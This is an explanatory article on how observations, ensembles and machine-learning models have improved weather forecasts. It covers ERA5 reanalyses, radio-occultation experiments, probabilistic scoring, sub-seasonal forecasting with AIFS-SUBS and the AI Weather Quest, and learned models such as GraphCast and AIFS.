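Reforecasts, which are hindcasts made with one fixed system over many years, can help isolate the effect of observations. ERA5 applies ECMWF's 2016 system to every year since 1940, and ECMWF has run ten-day forecasts from the resulting analyses. The model is always the same, so a long-term rise in the forecasts' skill comes mainly from better observations. The comparison is imperfect because some years have weather that is easier to predict and ECMWF used different estimates of the first guess's errors for different periods.

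Bell and colleagues (2021), in *The ERA5 global reanalysis*, count 53,000 observations a day in early 1950 and 570,000 a day at the end of 1978. The early observations came almost entirely from the surface. ERA5 has no upper-air measurements before the mid-1940s and no satellite data before 1970 (Hersbach, 2023, *ERA5 reanalysis now available from 1940*).

This was enough to reconstruct the northern hemisphere's large-scale weather reliably from the early 1940s. Soci and colleagues describe the early reanalysis for the southern hemisphere as "mainly statistical". It shows plausible weather, but often not the weather that occurred on the day. A forecast that starts from such an analysis has little chance of being accurate, however good the model.

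Later growth of the observing network improved Northern Hemisphere forecasts less. In the comparison by Thorpe and colleagues, forecasts from the fixed ERA-Interim system improved from 2001 at a fifth the rate of ECMWF's operational forecasts. If the operational forecasts gained one day of lead time per decade, better observations account for about five hours of that day.

This gain is far smaller than it would be if all the added readings were independent. Hersbach et al. report that ERA5 uses about 30 times as many observations for 2017 as for 1980. Thirty times as many independent readings would cut an error by about 80%, which would add 3.7 days of forecast range if errors double every day and a half. At five hours per decade, the actual gain over those 37 years would be about 18 hours. The comparison is rough, but the gap is large enough that most of the added readings probably overlapped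 with others or shared their errors.

Comparing two fixed systems over the same years instead shows the effect of a better system with much the same observations. *Operational global reanalysis* reports that forecasts from ERA5 gain up to one day of lead time over those from ERA-Interim. About ten years of development separate the two systems, so this gain alone is close to the long-run trend of a day per decade. It slightly overstates the effect of the better system, because ERA5 also includes some satellite data that ERA-Interim lacked.

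ERA6 will allow a stricter test of the early decades. Bell reports that for key variables it will have at least 50% more observations from ground stations, ships and other on-site instruments than ERA5 had, and in some cases more than twice as many. Hersbach and colleagues expect to publish the first part of ERA6, covering 2007 onwards, in late 2027.

### How satellites closed the gap between the hemispheres

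Around 1980, forecasts for the southern hemisphere were almost two days behind those for the northern hemisphere. Most of the southern hemisphere is ocean, with few balloons, aircraft or weather stations. Satellites cover it as well as they cover the north, and their readings are easier to interpret over water because the sea surface emits radiation more predictably than land does.

In one of its tests for ERA6, ECMWF added infrared readings from the Nimbus-4 satellite to a modern assimilation system for June to August 1970 and changed nothing else. The satellite's instrument pointed only straight down and measured patches 94 kilometres wide. According to Bell, the results still improved significantly in the southern hemisphere and the stratosphere, where there were almost no other observations.

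However, satellites were in orbit for years before forecasts for the Southern Hemisphere caught up with those for the north. The main improvement came between 1997 and 2001, when the error of one-day southern forecasts fell from 19.7 to 10.7 metres, according to Simmons and Hollingsworth. ECMWF introduced 4D-Var in November 1997 and then began to use raw microwave readings from the satellites. New instruments arrived in the same period, so the gain came from both data and methods.

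Part of the improvement in southern forecasts may have needed no new data. Simmons and Hollingsworth found that the errors, measured against balloon observations, began to fall about six months before 4D-Var was introduced. They link this to a May 1997 change in how the system represented errors in its first guess. That change also improved tropical forecasts, which may explain why the improvement appeared first in the comparison with balloons, many of which were in the southern subtropics.

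Reprocessing can improve old satellite observations without the launch of a new satellite. Before producing ERA5, ECMWF tested a reprocessed set of winds derived from satellite tracking of clouds between 1995 and 2013. Hersbach et al. report that the model's first guess agreed 10–30% better with the reprocessed low-level winds than with the original ones. Some of that gain comes from less noise in the winds used for the check.

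### Taking observations away

Forecasters can also measure the value of a type of observation by running the same system for the same dates with and without it and comparing the forecasts.

*Impact Study of Increased Radio Occultation Observations during the ROMEX Period* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared runs of NOAA's global model for September 2022 on a 25-kilometre grid. One run used no radio-occultation data, while another used the roughly 8,000 profiles a day that all the participating forecasting centres already used. Without the profiles, the model's existing temperature biases grew, and errors in six-hour temperature forecasts rose by up to 0.4 °C, mostly high above the tropics. The system also accepted 0.73% fewer balloon readings, because the short forecast it checks them against was less accurate and disagreed with more of them.

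An earlier ECMWF experiment tested forecasts for summer 2008, when more radio-occultation data were available than ever before, using 0, 5, 33, 67 or 100% of the profiles. Forecasts still improved when the share rose from 67% to 100%, especially high in the atmosphere, where the profiles corrected a bias in the model. Radio occultation contributed far more than its share of the data, since it supplied only 2–3% of ECMWF's observations at about that time.

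These experiments measure what an observation adds to all the others, which can be much less than it would contribute alone. If two instruments provide overlapping information, removing either one does little harm, even if removing both would ruin the forecast. Adding up the losses from separate experiments therefore doesn't give the value of the whole network.

How much observations improve a forecast also depends on the system that uses them. Simmons and Hollingsworth cite experiments from 2001 in which satellite data improved Northern Hemisphere forecasts considerably more than in similar experiments from 1997, because the methods for using the data had improved.

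### Multiplying one kind of observation

Radio occultation is also the best-studied case of what happens when the number of observations of one type grows many times over. Harnisch, Healy and colleagues (2013), in *Scaling of GNSS radio occultation impact with observation number*, simulated between 2,000 and 128,000 profiles a day, at a time when about 2,500 real ones were available. They added the simulated profiles to the real observations of every other type for July and August 2008.

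To estimate the benefit, they ran ten versions of ECMWF's data assimilation in parallel, each with slightly different random errors in the observations and the model. The spread among the ten analyses indicates how uncertain the analysis is. Adding profiles always reduced the spread, even when the number rose from 64,000 to 128,000 a day. But 16,000 a day already gave about half the benefit of 128,000.

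Harnisch and colleagues interpreted the absence of saturation cautiously. Their method computes the uncertainty from the errors the system assumes, and it assumes that errors in different observations are independent. Under that assumption more data always help, as in the second column of the table of temperature readings above. The simulation therefore could not detect the correlated errors that would stop the improvement in practice.

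ROMEX, an international project, tested the question with real data. It collected about 35,000 profiles a day from government satellites and private companies for September to November 2022, roughly three times as many as NOAA was using in its daily forecasts. Zhang, Shao and colleagues ran their model with 0, 8,000, 20,000 and 35,000 profiles a day. The table shows the effect on six-hour temperature forecasts at 200 hPa, about 12 kilometres up, where the profiles help most.

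| Profiles per day | Reduction in error compared with no profiles | Gain for each thousand profiles added |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 3.2% | 0.40 points |
| 20,000 | 5.3% | 0.18 points |
| 35,000 | 6.8% | 0.10 points |

Although Zhang, Shao and colleagues found no consistent sign of saturation, the benefit grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of profiles. Each doubling cut the error by another 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points, so each further cut of that size would need twice as many additional profiles as the last. If that pattern held, 128,000 profiles a day would bring the total reduction to about 10%. If the whole initial error fell by 10%, forecasts would gain five or six hours.

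The benefit also faded during the forecast. Going from 8,000 to 20,000 profiles improved the starting temperatures by more than 8% at around 150 hPa in the north and the tropics, but the improvement had fallen below 1% by day 5. In the southern hemisphere, the improvement was more than 10% at the start, over a deep layer, and still 2–3% on day 5. If all the error came from the starting state and grew by the same factor everywhere, the percentage would have stayed the same for several days. It shrank because the model and the remaining errors in the analysis kept adding new errors.

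More profiles did not help everywhere. Near the ground, 35,000 were hardly better than 20,000. In the southern stratosphere, 35,000 were worse, because the extra data further warmed a layer of the model's air that was already too warm. These results cover one month and one forecasting system, and a system that handled biases better might get more from the same data.

### Initial conditions or models?

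Källén and Magnusson tried to divide ECMWF's progress over 30 years between better models, better data assimilation and more observations. They used forecasts from ERA-Interim to show what observations alone had contributed. For the other two, they used Lorenz's 1982 equation for error growth, extended with a term for errors that the model adds during the forecast.

The study ranks model improvements first, better initial conditions second and additional observations last, but its summary gives no percentages. ERA-Interim begins in 1979, so the comparison leaves out the arrival of routine satellite data, and the study concentrates on the middle of the troposphere outside the tropics. A study of the southern hemisphere starting in 1960 would surely have ranked observations much higher.

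This ranking is consistent with Craig's estimate that most of the remaining gain lies in initial conditions. As models improve, they add less error, so errors in the initial conditions make up more of what is left.

### Forecasts straight from observations

ECMWF is now trying to forecast without an analysis. Its AI-DOP (direct observation prediction) project trains a neural network to predict future observations from past ones. Unlike most learned weather models, the network needs neither a reanalysis for training nor an analysis to start from, so it doesn't inherit their errors.

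ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes the prototype as it stood in early November 2026. The network reads the latest 30 hours of observations in five six-hour blocks and builds an internal description of the atmosphere. It uses this description to predict, on a regular grid, what instruments will measure next. Two versions run every day, at resolutions of about 100 and 30 kilometres. They use only some of the available observation types, though these include satellite radiation measurements, radio occultation, balloons, aircraft and ground stations.

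This approach could ease the problem of conversion, because the network learns for itself how radiation relates to later temperatures and winds. A forecast can also be ready within minutes of the latest observations, and ECMWF sees no fundamental obstacle to updating it every hour or half hour. A forecast for Friday that starts from observations six hours newer has six hours less for its errors to grow. That gain is about as large as the one the profile experiments suggest for 128,000 radio occultations a day.

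AI-DOP is still a research system, and ECMWF's regular forecasts still start from an analysis. ECMWF says its experiments with the system have produced skilful medium-range forecasts. But real-time data arrive late, with gaps and faults, and instruments are added and retired. *DAWP* (2025) points to another weakness of such models. They are trained on scattered readings but produce complete maps. To forecast further ahead, they must use those maps as input, even though the maps look unlike the data they started with.

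Other learned systems show how much accuracy the analysis still provides. *HealDA* (2026) compares several that forecast from observations without ECMWF's analysis. For three earlier ones, the error in 500 hPa height was 2.4 to 3.8 times that of ECMWF's ensemble at the start and 1.4 to 1.8 times on day 5. HealDA itself, which estimates the starting state for an existing learned weather model, had an error about 1.8 times the ensemble's at the start and 16–19% larger on day 5, which puts it roughly eight to nine hours behind at the rate the ensemble's errors grew. Small differences between the systems mean little because their scores come from different years and grids, but the gap at the start is too large for that to explain.

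### What a far denser network could fix

A denser network would help most where data are now sparse. Winds over the tropical oceans are a good candidate, since a gap there led to the failed forecast for Europe in February 2014. Radio occultation can't fill that gap directly because it measures temperature, pressure and humidity, from which the system has to infer the wind. Direct wind measurements would probably improve a week-ahead forecast more than the same number of extra temperature readings over Europe.

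The twin experiments suggest that cutting the initial error to a tenth would extend forecasts by three to five days. Even if measurement errors were independent, that cut would take about a hundred times as many readings of the same quality. If returns are logarithmic, as they were in ROMEX, adding more of the existing instruments could never realistically achieve it. Much of the reduction would have to come from new kinds of measurement, better calibration and better assimilation.

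With unlimited money, sensors could stand a kilometre apart over the whole planet, at 100 heights, each reporting once an hour. They would send about 1.2 trillion readings a day, 20,000 times the 60 million that ECMWF now makes available to its system. A 9-kilometre model could use them only as averages over its cells, and a 1-kilometre model would need far more computation and still have errors of its own.

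Such a network would greatly improve forecasts of thunderstorms over the next few hours, but it would improve forecasts of next week's weather much less. Judt estimates that capturing even the smallest features would extend forecasts by two days at most, and these sensors would still miss eddies smaller than a kilometre.

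## Ensembles, averages and forecasts beyond two weeks

However good the observations are, many slightly different states of the atmosphere fit them. Forecasting centres therefore run an ensemble of forecasts, varying the starting state and often the model's physics, to estimate how likely each outcome is. Ensembles are also the main tool for sub-seasonal forecasts, which look two to six weeks ahead. Forecasters can't predict the weather on a given day that far ahead, but they can sometimes predict whether a week is likely to be warm or wet.

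### How forecasters build an ensemble

In 1969 the American meteorologist Edward Epstein proposed forecasting uncertainty directly, with equations for the average of every weather variable and for how the errors in each pair of variables are related. For a model with 3.6 billion starting values, this would require tracking about 6.5 billion billion pairs. In 1974 Cecil Leith examined an approximation that needed less computing: running the ordinary model several times from slightly different states and treating the results as a sample. He found that as few as eight runs could give a good estimate of the average.

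ECMWF and the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction began running global ensembles as part of their regular forecasts in late 1992, according to *Twenty-five years of ensemble prediction at ECMWF* (Buizza, Alonso-Balmaseda and colleagues, 2017). Thirteen centres now contribute such forecasts to a shared archive, described in ECMWF's *TIGGE at 20* (2026).

Fifty forecasts are a tiny sample for a model with billions of starting values, so forecasters choose the differences between them carefully. *The Forecast Skill Horizon* (Buizza and Leutbecher, 2015) describes how ECMWF did this in 2012–13. Some of the differences came from ten parallel data assimilations. ECMWF also added error patterns that the model amplifies especially fast in the first days, because errors that fade do little harm.

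ECMWF also varied the model's physics. During each run, it multiplied the effects of the parameterizations by random factors and randomly returned some energy from unresolved eddies to the larger flow. Without such changes, the forecasts would all share the same model errors and be too similar.

### Why the average beats a single forecast

Suppose the ensemble is realistic, so that the actual weather behaves like one more member. Let σ² be the variance among the members. The actual weather and any one member both stray independently from the centre of the range, so the mean squared error of a single member is 2σ². The average of N members stays close to the centre, and its mean squared error is only

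σ² × (1 + 1/N)

The average of 50 members has a root-mean-square error 29% smaller than that of a typical member. Averaging eight members achieves seven eighths of the possible reduction in squared error, which fits Leith's result.

The ensemble average's advantage over ECMWF's unperturbed forecast is smaller at first, because that forecast starts from the best available analysis, but the advantage grows with lead time. Once no information about the starting state remains, a single forecast does worse than climatology, while the average of a large ensemble is the same as climatology.

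The ensemble average is more accurate than a single member because it leaves out details that nobody can predict, but it can also show weather that no member forecasts. If half the members put a storm over Ireland and half put it over Denmark, the average shows two weak lows. Anyone worried about storm damage therefore needs to see the individual members.

The formula also provides a check on the ensemble. Over many forecasts, the squared error of the average should roughly equal the variance among the members. If the error is larger, the ensemble understates the uncertainty. A useful ensemble should also spread out more on days when the forecast turns out worse. Haiden found this pattern in ECMWF's five-day forecasts of surface temperature, at least for errors averaged over a large area.

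### Scoring a 30% chance of rain

If 15 of 50 ensemble members predict rain on Friday, the simplest estimate of the chance of rain is 15/50, or 30%. This estimate is slightly uncertain because the sample is small. If the true chance is 30%, the share of members predicting rain will typically differ from it by about 6 percentage points.

To check a 30% chance of rain, forecasters have to collect many occasions on which the forecast was 30% and count how often it rained, because one day's weather can't show whether the probability was right. The forecasts are calibrated if it rained on about 30% of those occasions and if the other forecast probabilities also match how often it rained.

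Calibration alone isn't enough, because a forecaster who gives the climatological chance of rain every day is calibrated too. The Brier score also rewards forecasts that tell wet days from dry ones. For each forecast it takes the squared difference between the probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

A 30% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.49 if it rains and 0.09 if it stays dry, and lower scores are better. The next table uses an invented place where half the days are settled and half are unsettled. It rains on 10% of the settled days and 50% of the unsettled ones. The skill score is the fraction by which a forecast's Brier score is lower than climatology's.

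| Forecast | Chance given on settled days | Chance given on unsettled days | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climatology | 30% | 30% | 0.21 | 0 |
| Calibrated ensemble | 10% | 50% | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Yes-or-no forecast | 0% | 100% | 0.30 | −0.43 |

The yes-or-no forecast sorts the days exactly as well as the ensemble does, but it scores worse than climatology because it is far too confident. A forecaster who knows the yes-or-no forecast's past record can replace every "no" with 10% and every "yes" with 50%, and the corrected forecast also scores 0.17. This kind of correction, called calibration, needs a long record of past forecasts. In 2012–13 ECMWF compared each new forecast with 500 hindcasts, made with five members for five dates in each of the previous 20 years.

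For temperature and other continuous quantities, forecasters use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It applies the same squared difference to every threshold, such as the chance that the temperature stays below 5 °C, below 6 °C and so on, and adds up the results:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − O(x))² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the value will be at most x, and O(x) is 1 if the observed value was at most x and 0 otherwise. For a single forecast the score equals the absolute error, so single forecasts and ensembles can be compared on the same scale.

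### How the horizon depends on the question

Buizza and Leutbecher used this score to measure how long ECMWF's ensemble stays better than climatology. They took 107 forecasts from July 2012 to July 2013, each with 51 members and running for 32 days, and removed the model's average bias. For comparison, they built a second ensemble from past weather at the same time of year. They defined the horizon as the lead time at which the forecasts stopped being significantly better than this climatological ensemble.

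The horizon for local values at a single moment was 16 to 23 days, depending on the variable and region. Averaging over time or large areas extended it in most cases. The horizons below are in days and apply to the northern hemisphere outside the tropics. "Large features" means features of roughly 3,000 kilometres or more.

| Variable | Local, one moment | Local, eight-day average | Large features, one moment | Large features, eight-day average |
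|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 hPa height | 21 | 26 | 23 | Over 28 |
| 850 hPa temperature | 23 | Over 28 | Over 32 | Over 28 |
| 850 hPa west–east wind | 17 | 23 | 27.5 | Over 28 |

The entries marked "over" are lower bounds because the forecasts ran for no more than 32 days. Across all variables and regions, each extra day of averaging added about half a day to the horizon. Part of this gain could come from labelling each average by its middle day, since an eight-day average centred on day 20 also includes day 16, which is easier to predict. Buizza and Leutbecher checked for this and found that the averages were still more predictable than the individual days in them.

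Even forecasts of local values had some skill beyond two weeks, but the test was lenient. It counted any statistically detectable advantage over climatology, however small, and a larger sample of forecasts makes smaller advantages detectable. With 28 forecasts instead of 107, the horizon for local 500 hPa height fell from about 21 days to 18.5. By the customary threshold, an anomaly correlation of 0.6, the ensemble average is useful for only about 10 days. Most users would gain very little from the skill that remains between day 10 and day 21.

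Bias mattered too, especially for averages. Bias correction extended the horizon for eight-day average temperature at 850 hPa in the tropics from 6.5 days to more than 28. Averaging cancels much of the daily variation in the weather but leaves a constant bias unchanged, so the bias dominates what is left.

No natural line divides forecasts of weather from forecasts of averages. ECMWF points out that even an "instantaneous, local" value is an average over a grid cell and a time step. A forecast horizon in days therefore means little unless the forecaster states the quantity, the size of the area, the length of the period and the threshold it refers to.

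### What stays predictable for weeks

Some parts of the climate system change more slowly than the weather and make some kinds of weather more likely. Suppose a patch of warm ocean raises a region's temperature by 1 °C for a month, while individual days typically vary by 4 °C. The chance that a given day will be warmer than normal rises only from 50% to 60%. In a weekly average, warm and cold days partly cancel. If a week is worth about three independent days, the typical variation falls to 2.3 °C, and the chance of a warmer-than-normal week is 67%. The ocean adds 1 °C in both cases, but the effect is easier to see in the weekly average.

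The ocean can provide such a signal because it stores a lot of heat and its surface temperature changes slowly. During El Niño, unusually warm water in the tropical Pacific moves the main areas of tropical rain, which alters large-scale winds far away. Buizza and Leutbecher cite ECMWF's first seasonal forecasting system, which predicted the 1997–98 El Niño six months ahead. Soil moisture and sea ice can provide a signal in the same way.

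The Madden–Julian Oscillation (MJO), a region of heavy tropical rain that moves eastward around the globe in 30 to 60 days, is a faster-changing source of predictability. Peings, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subseasonal Forecasting and MJO Teleconnections in Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models*, explain that the MJO sends out large atmospheric waves that reach the mid-latitudes and affect rain and temperature extremes in the western United States. A forecaster who knows where the rain is now therefore has some idea of where it will be in three weeks and how it may affect weather elsewhere.

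In winter, strong westerly winds normally circle the North Pole in the stratosphere. Large waves from below sometimes disrupt these winds, and the air there can warm by tens of degrees within days, which is called a sudden stratospheric warming. The disturbance often moves down over the following weeks and makes cold spells in northern Europe more likely. Because the stratosphere recovers slowly, cold spells can remain more likely for a month or more.

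In the many weeks without a strong MJO or a recent warming, forecasters have little basis for a prediction. Peings and colleagues found that, in hindcasts for 2004–2023, two models with machine-learned components predicted the MJO about as well as ECMWF's physics-based model, but all three had low skill in the mid-latitudes.

Forecasts of the slow patterns have improved quickly. Buizza and Leutbecher report that ECMWF's skilful range for the Madden-Julian Oscillation (MJO) grew by about one day per year from 2004, ten times the usual rate for daily weather, and reached about 27 days in 2013. Earlier models simulated tropical rain too poorly to keep the MJO going, so chaos had probably not been the main obstacle.

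### Forecasts for weeks two to six in 2026

ECMWF has begun experimental real-time forecasts with AIFS-SUBS, its first learned model for the sub-seasonal range. The model forecasts in 24-hour steps, rather than the six-hour steps of ECMWF's learned ensemble for shorter ranges, so errors have fewer steps in which to build up. In *AIFS-SUBS*, Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (2026) tested the model on the years 2007–2011, which they had kept out of the training data. They needed several years because warmings and strong MJO episodes are rare.

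From week 2 to week 6, AIFS-SUBS was about as skilful overall as ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. It was better for many tropical variables in week 2 but worse in weeks 5 and 6 for some important variables, including surface temperature. One AIFS-SUBS forecast takes about 200 times less energy to run, partly because the model is much coarser, with a grid of about 1 degree and 18 levels. ECMWF could use the energy saved to run much larger ensembles.

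The clearest improvement is in the MJO. AIFS-SUBS made skilful forecasts of its rain-cloud component, which satellites track through the heat radiated to space, about eight days further ahead than the physics-based model. On the full index, which also includes winds at two heights, AIFS-SUBS matched or exceeded the physics-based model. The eight-day gain is for one component of a tropical pattern and doesn't mean that weather forecasts for London or Chicago extend eight days further.

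ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), which announced the real-time forecasts, also reports that 45 ensemble members predicted the stratospheric warming of 10 November 2026 at a lead time of 17 days. This is encouraging, but the count doesn't give a probability without the size of the ensemble, and one success doesn't show how often the model predicts warmings that don't happen.

Progress in forecasting extremes is harder to find. Haiden reports that ECMWF's forecasts of extreme surface temperatures have some skill up to week 5, but with no clear trend since 2020. Skill drops most between week 2 and week 2.5, about when information from the starting state should run out. These results mainly reflect the physics-based ensemble, and six years is a short time to detect a trend. But a new model that only matches that ensemble is unlikely to forecast extremes much better.

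### The AI Weather Quest and the MIT correction

ECMWF launched the AI Weather Quest in 2025 to compare sub-seasonal forecasts in real time. Teams submit forecasts each week before anyone knows the outcome, so they can't tune their models to it. They forecast average temperature, average pressure and total rainfall for week 3 (days 19–25) and week 4 (days 26–32). For each place, they give probabilities for five categories, from the lowest fifth of past values to the highest.

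The contest's score adds up the squared differences between forecast and outcome at the boundaries between categories, much as the CRPS does at every threshold. A skill of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than giving each category 20%. Skill is very low in practice. A forecaster who can always tell which way to tilt the odds, and correctly gives the five categories 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30% or the reverse, has a skill of only 0.08. Doubling that to 0.16 would take a somewhat stronger tilt, with about 6% for the least likely category and 34% for the most likely.

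In the first two seasons, from September 2025 to February 2026, the leading entry was MicroDuet, from a team that includes researchers at Microsoft and MIT. *The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) found that it significantly outperformed ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for every variable and lead time. The best model trained only on past weather and the best hybrid, which combined past weather with physics-based forecasts, showed few significant gains over that ensemble except for rainfall. Only five models beat climatology at both lead times in the first season, and only seven did in the second. Other teams have done well since then. ECMWF's *Awards Webinars* lists three different top scorers for March to May 2026.

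The method behind MicroDuet was widely reported in October 2026 as an MIT advance. The primary paper is Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues (2026), *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning*, which also appeared in Nature. Their method, probabilistic bias correction, adjusts a weather model's probabilities after it runs, without changing the model. One part learns from past forecasts how far the probabilities are usually off at each place and time of year. Another blends the forecast with recent observations and climatology, and the method then averages the two results.

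Guan and colleagues tested the new method on ECMWF forecasts from 2016 to 2024. ECMWF's own bias correction gave a skill of 0.07–0.10 for temperature and 0.06–0.11 for pressure. The new method raised temperature skill by 26–37% and pressure skill by 16–32%. For rainfall, ECMWF's corrected forecasts had almost no skill, and the new method reached about 0.07. Much of the improvement came from the part of the method that uses recent observations, so it adds some information as well as removing bias.

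MIT's announcement, *Researchers improve weather forecasts looking two to six weeks out* (Winn, 2026), reports that the technique "doubled forecasting accuracy" when applied to a leading model. *AI Weather Quest*, the MicroEnsemble team's page, states more clearly that MicroDuet had twice the skill of ECMWF's bias-corrected forecast. MicroDuet also includes a separate neural-network correction, so the gain can't all be attributed to the new method. Winn also describes the forecasts as the first to beat climatology between two and six weeks, but the paper's figures contradict this for temperature and pressure, and its tests cover only weeks 3 and 4.

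The improvement could still be valuable. An energy company that makes hundreds of decisions a year can profit from slightly better odds, even if individual forecasts are often wrong. For floods from 2016 to 2026, the correction raised the skill of extreme-rainfall forecasts by 76–92%, though that skill was only 0.04–0.06 to begin with. In November 2025, MicroDuet also gave early warning of a cold outbreak in the eastern United States that ECMWF's corrected forecast missed.

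### The limit on a single day's weather

*New weather model may finally offer a reliable six-week forecast* (Paul, 2026) presents the correction as a challenge to 50 years of chaos theory. Judah Cohen, the MIT researcher on the team, also doubts the two-week limit. He argues in Winn's article that the atmosphere keeps returning to a few patterns, and that one pattern makes the next predictable.

Cohen may well be right about the patterns, but this would not extend forecasts of individual days. A pattern such as persistent high pressure over Greenland can last for weeks and make cold weather in northern Europe more likely throughout, but it doesn't determine when each front arrives, and the two-week limit applies to that timing. In week 4, two members of an ensemble differ about as much as two days drawn at random from similar seasons, and correcting the ensemble's probabilities doesn't bring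 them closer together.

Buizza and Leutbecher, whose forecast horizons are much longer than two weeks, don't dispute Lorenz's mechanism either. They expect errors in forecasts of the daily weather to reach their maximum however small they start, while the ocean and other slow influences continue to affect the probabilities of different weather conditions.

A 2008 estimate by Kleeman is the hardest result to reconcile with a two-week limit. In that study, forecasts for the mid-latitudes took about 45 days to become indistinguishable from climatology, even though the model did not predict changes in the ocean. However, the model was too coarse to reproduce the rapid growth of errors in thunderstorms. The study also used ensembles of thousands of members to detect very faint differences, so it measured how long any trace of the starting state survives, which can be much longer than a forecast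 for a particular day stays useful.

ECMWF's forecast for Christmas 2026 shows how little such a trace may help in predicting a single day. On 29 November, AIFS-SUBS predicted that the week of 21–28 December would be about 1 °C warmer than normal in most of Europe. ECMWF describes this as a shift in likelihood and warns that forecasts for week 4 are highly uncertain. If daily temperatures typically vary by 4 °C, as in the earlier example, the chance of a warmer-than-normal Christmas Day is about 60%.

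## What machine-learning weather models have added

The clearest gains from machine-learning weather models are in forecasts for the next two weeks. In 2025, ECMWF began issuing daily machine-learning forecasts, whose errors are typically 5–15% smaller than those of its physics-based model. Physics-based forecasting took roughly a decade to improve by that much. Both kinds of forecast start from the same estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, so the difference comes from the model.

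### How a learned model works

Most learned weather models predict how the weather will change over the next few hours and add that change to the present state. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, describe the scheme as

new state = current state + f(current state, earlier states)

This looks like the time step of a physics-based model, but f is a neural network. Its developers train it on about 40 years of ERA5, or about 58,000 six-hour steps, rather than writing the laws of motion into it. The network receives the weather at one moment and predicts the weather 6 to 24 hours later. An algorithm then adjusts the network's internal numbers to bring the prediction closer to ERA5.

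To forecast further ahead, the model uses its own output as the next input. A 15-day forecast takes 60 six-hour steps, compared with about 3,000 steps in ECMWF's physics-based model. Developers often also train the network on several steps in a row so that its forecasts stay realistic when it runs on its own output.

The length of a learned model's time step strongly affects how long its forecasts stay accurate. Pangu-Weather, an early learned model, consists of four networks with steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, ran each network alone. The anomaly correlation stayed above 0.6 for 9.3 days with the 24-hour network but only 2.0 days with the 1-hour network. Shorter steps give errors more chances to build up, but Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how errors grow inside the networks.

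Learned models still depend on physics-based ones, which help to produce both ERA5 and the starting analysis. Apart from experiments such as ECMWF's AI-DOP, learned models therefore replace only the last stage of forecasting. Beucler and colleagues warn that if physics-based modelling deteriorates, so will the learned models' data and starting analyses.

### Why the first models blurred the weather

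Suppose a storm will bring gusts of either 10 or 30 metres per second, with equal odds. A forecast of 20 matches neither outcome and is always wrong by 10, so its average squared error is 100. A forecast of 30 is right half the time and wrong by 20 the other half, so its average squared error is 200. A network trained to minimise squared error therefore learns to forecast 20.

The same thing happens to weather maps. A sharp front in the wrong place counts as two errors, one where the front should be and one where it was forecast. A smooth, weak front produces a smaller error. Training a model to minimize absolute error has a similar effect, because the best forecast is then the median of the possible outcomes.

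Newer models avoid this by producing an ensemble and training on a score for probabilistic forecasts, usually the CRPS. In the example, a single forecast of 20 has a CRPS of 10. An ensemble with half its members at 10 and half at 30 has a CRPS of 5, so the network scores better by forecasting gusts that can occur.

ECMWF's learned ensemble and Google DeepMind's FGN add random numbers inside the network and produce each ensemble member directly. GenCast, an earlier Google DeepMind model, uses diffusion, which turns random noise into a plausible weather map over many passes through the network. This gives sharp maps but takes longer.

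Training on the CRPS has a possible weakness. Developers usually apply the score to each variable and place separately, so it doesn't directly reward getting combinations right, such as strong winds around low pressure. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, checked how wind and pressure vary together in forecasts of tropical cyclones. FGN and GenCast both made the storms too weak, but after the researchers allowed for that, the relationship was much like the one in ECMWF's analyses.

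Blurring doesn't explain the learned models' good scores for the large-scale flow, although smoothing alone does lower the root-mean-square error. Magnusson (2025), in *Machine Learning in NWP*, compared how much the 500 hPa height varies between six-day forecasts for different dates. It varied by 120 metres in ECMWF's single learned forecast, 121 in the physics-based one and 124 in the analyses. The average of the physics-based ensemble, which is smooth, varied by only 110 metres. The learned forecast loses detail mainly in smaller features.

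### Why 10^30 years of records weren't needed

The success of these models surprised many meteorologists. Before neural networks, the obvious way to forecast from past weather was to find a day in the records that closely matched today and see what happened next. Lorenz was sceptical of this approach, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite a later estimate that it would need about 10^30 years of records.

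These numbers are so large because every part of the map has to match at once. Suppose the weather in any one region resembles today's on one day in ten. If the globe had 30 such regions and they varied independently, all 30 would match on only one day in 10^30.

A neural network can forecast without a matching past day because it learns a smooth function that also gives reasonable answers between its training examples. The next six hours over France depend mostly on the weather nearby, so a single global map provides many partly separate training examples. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also point to evidence that learned models apply what they have learned from storms in one region to similar storms in another. The old estimate may have been sound for matching whole maps, but it was a poor guide to how much data other methods would need.

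Another explanation, from Hassanzadeh and colleagues, is that ERA5 leaves out small, fast features such as individual thunderstorm plumes, so a network trained on it can learn their average effect on the larger flow without simulating them. In physics-based models, these features either require imperfect parameterizations or produce fast-growing errors.

### From Pangu-Weather to daily forecasts

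Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast, both published in 2023, showed that a learned model could compete with the best physics-based forecasts on standard scores. Both produced single forecasts, and GenCast, published in Nature in 2025, extended the approach to ensembles. The networks differ widely in design, but according to Beucler and colleagues, recent comparisons suggest that the skill does not depend on any one design, provided the network is flexible enough and well trained.

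These models are now mainly of historical interest. ECMWF launched its own machine-learning model, AIFS Single, which produces a single forecast, on 25 February 2025, and an ensemble version, AIFS ENS, on 1 July. Haiden and Chevallier report that both outperform their physics-based counterparts for most variables, near the ground and higher up.

The table compares these gains with the earlier rates of progress in physics-based forecasts. The temperature figures come from Haiden and the rainfall figure from Haiden and Chevallier.

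| Forecast | Improvement from AIFS | Time the same gain took before |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature at 850 hPa, day 5 | 10% less error | About 8 years |
| Temperature near the ground | 10–15% less error | 11–17 years |
| Rainfall | About 10%, or 0.5–1 day of lead time | 5–10 years at one day per decade |

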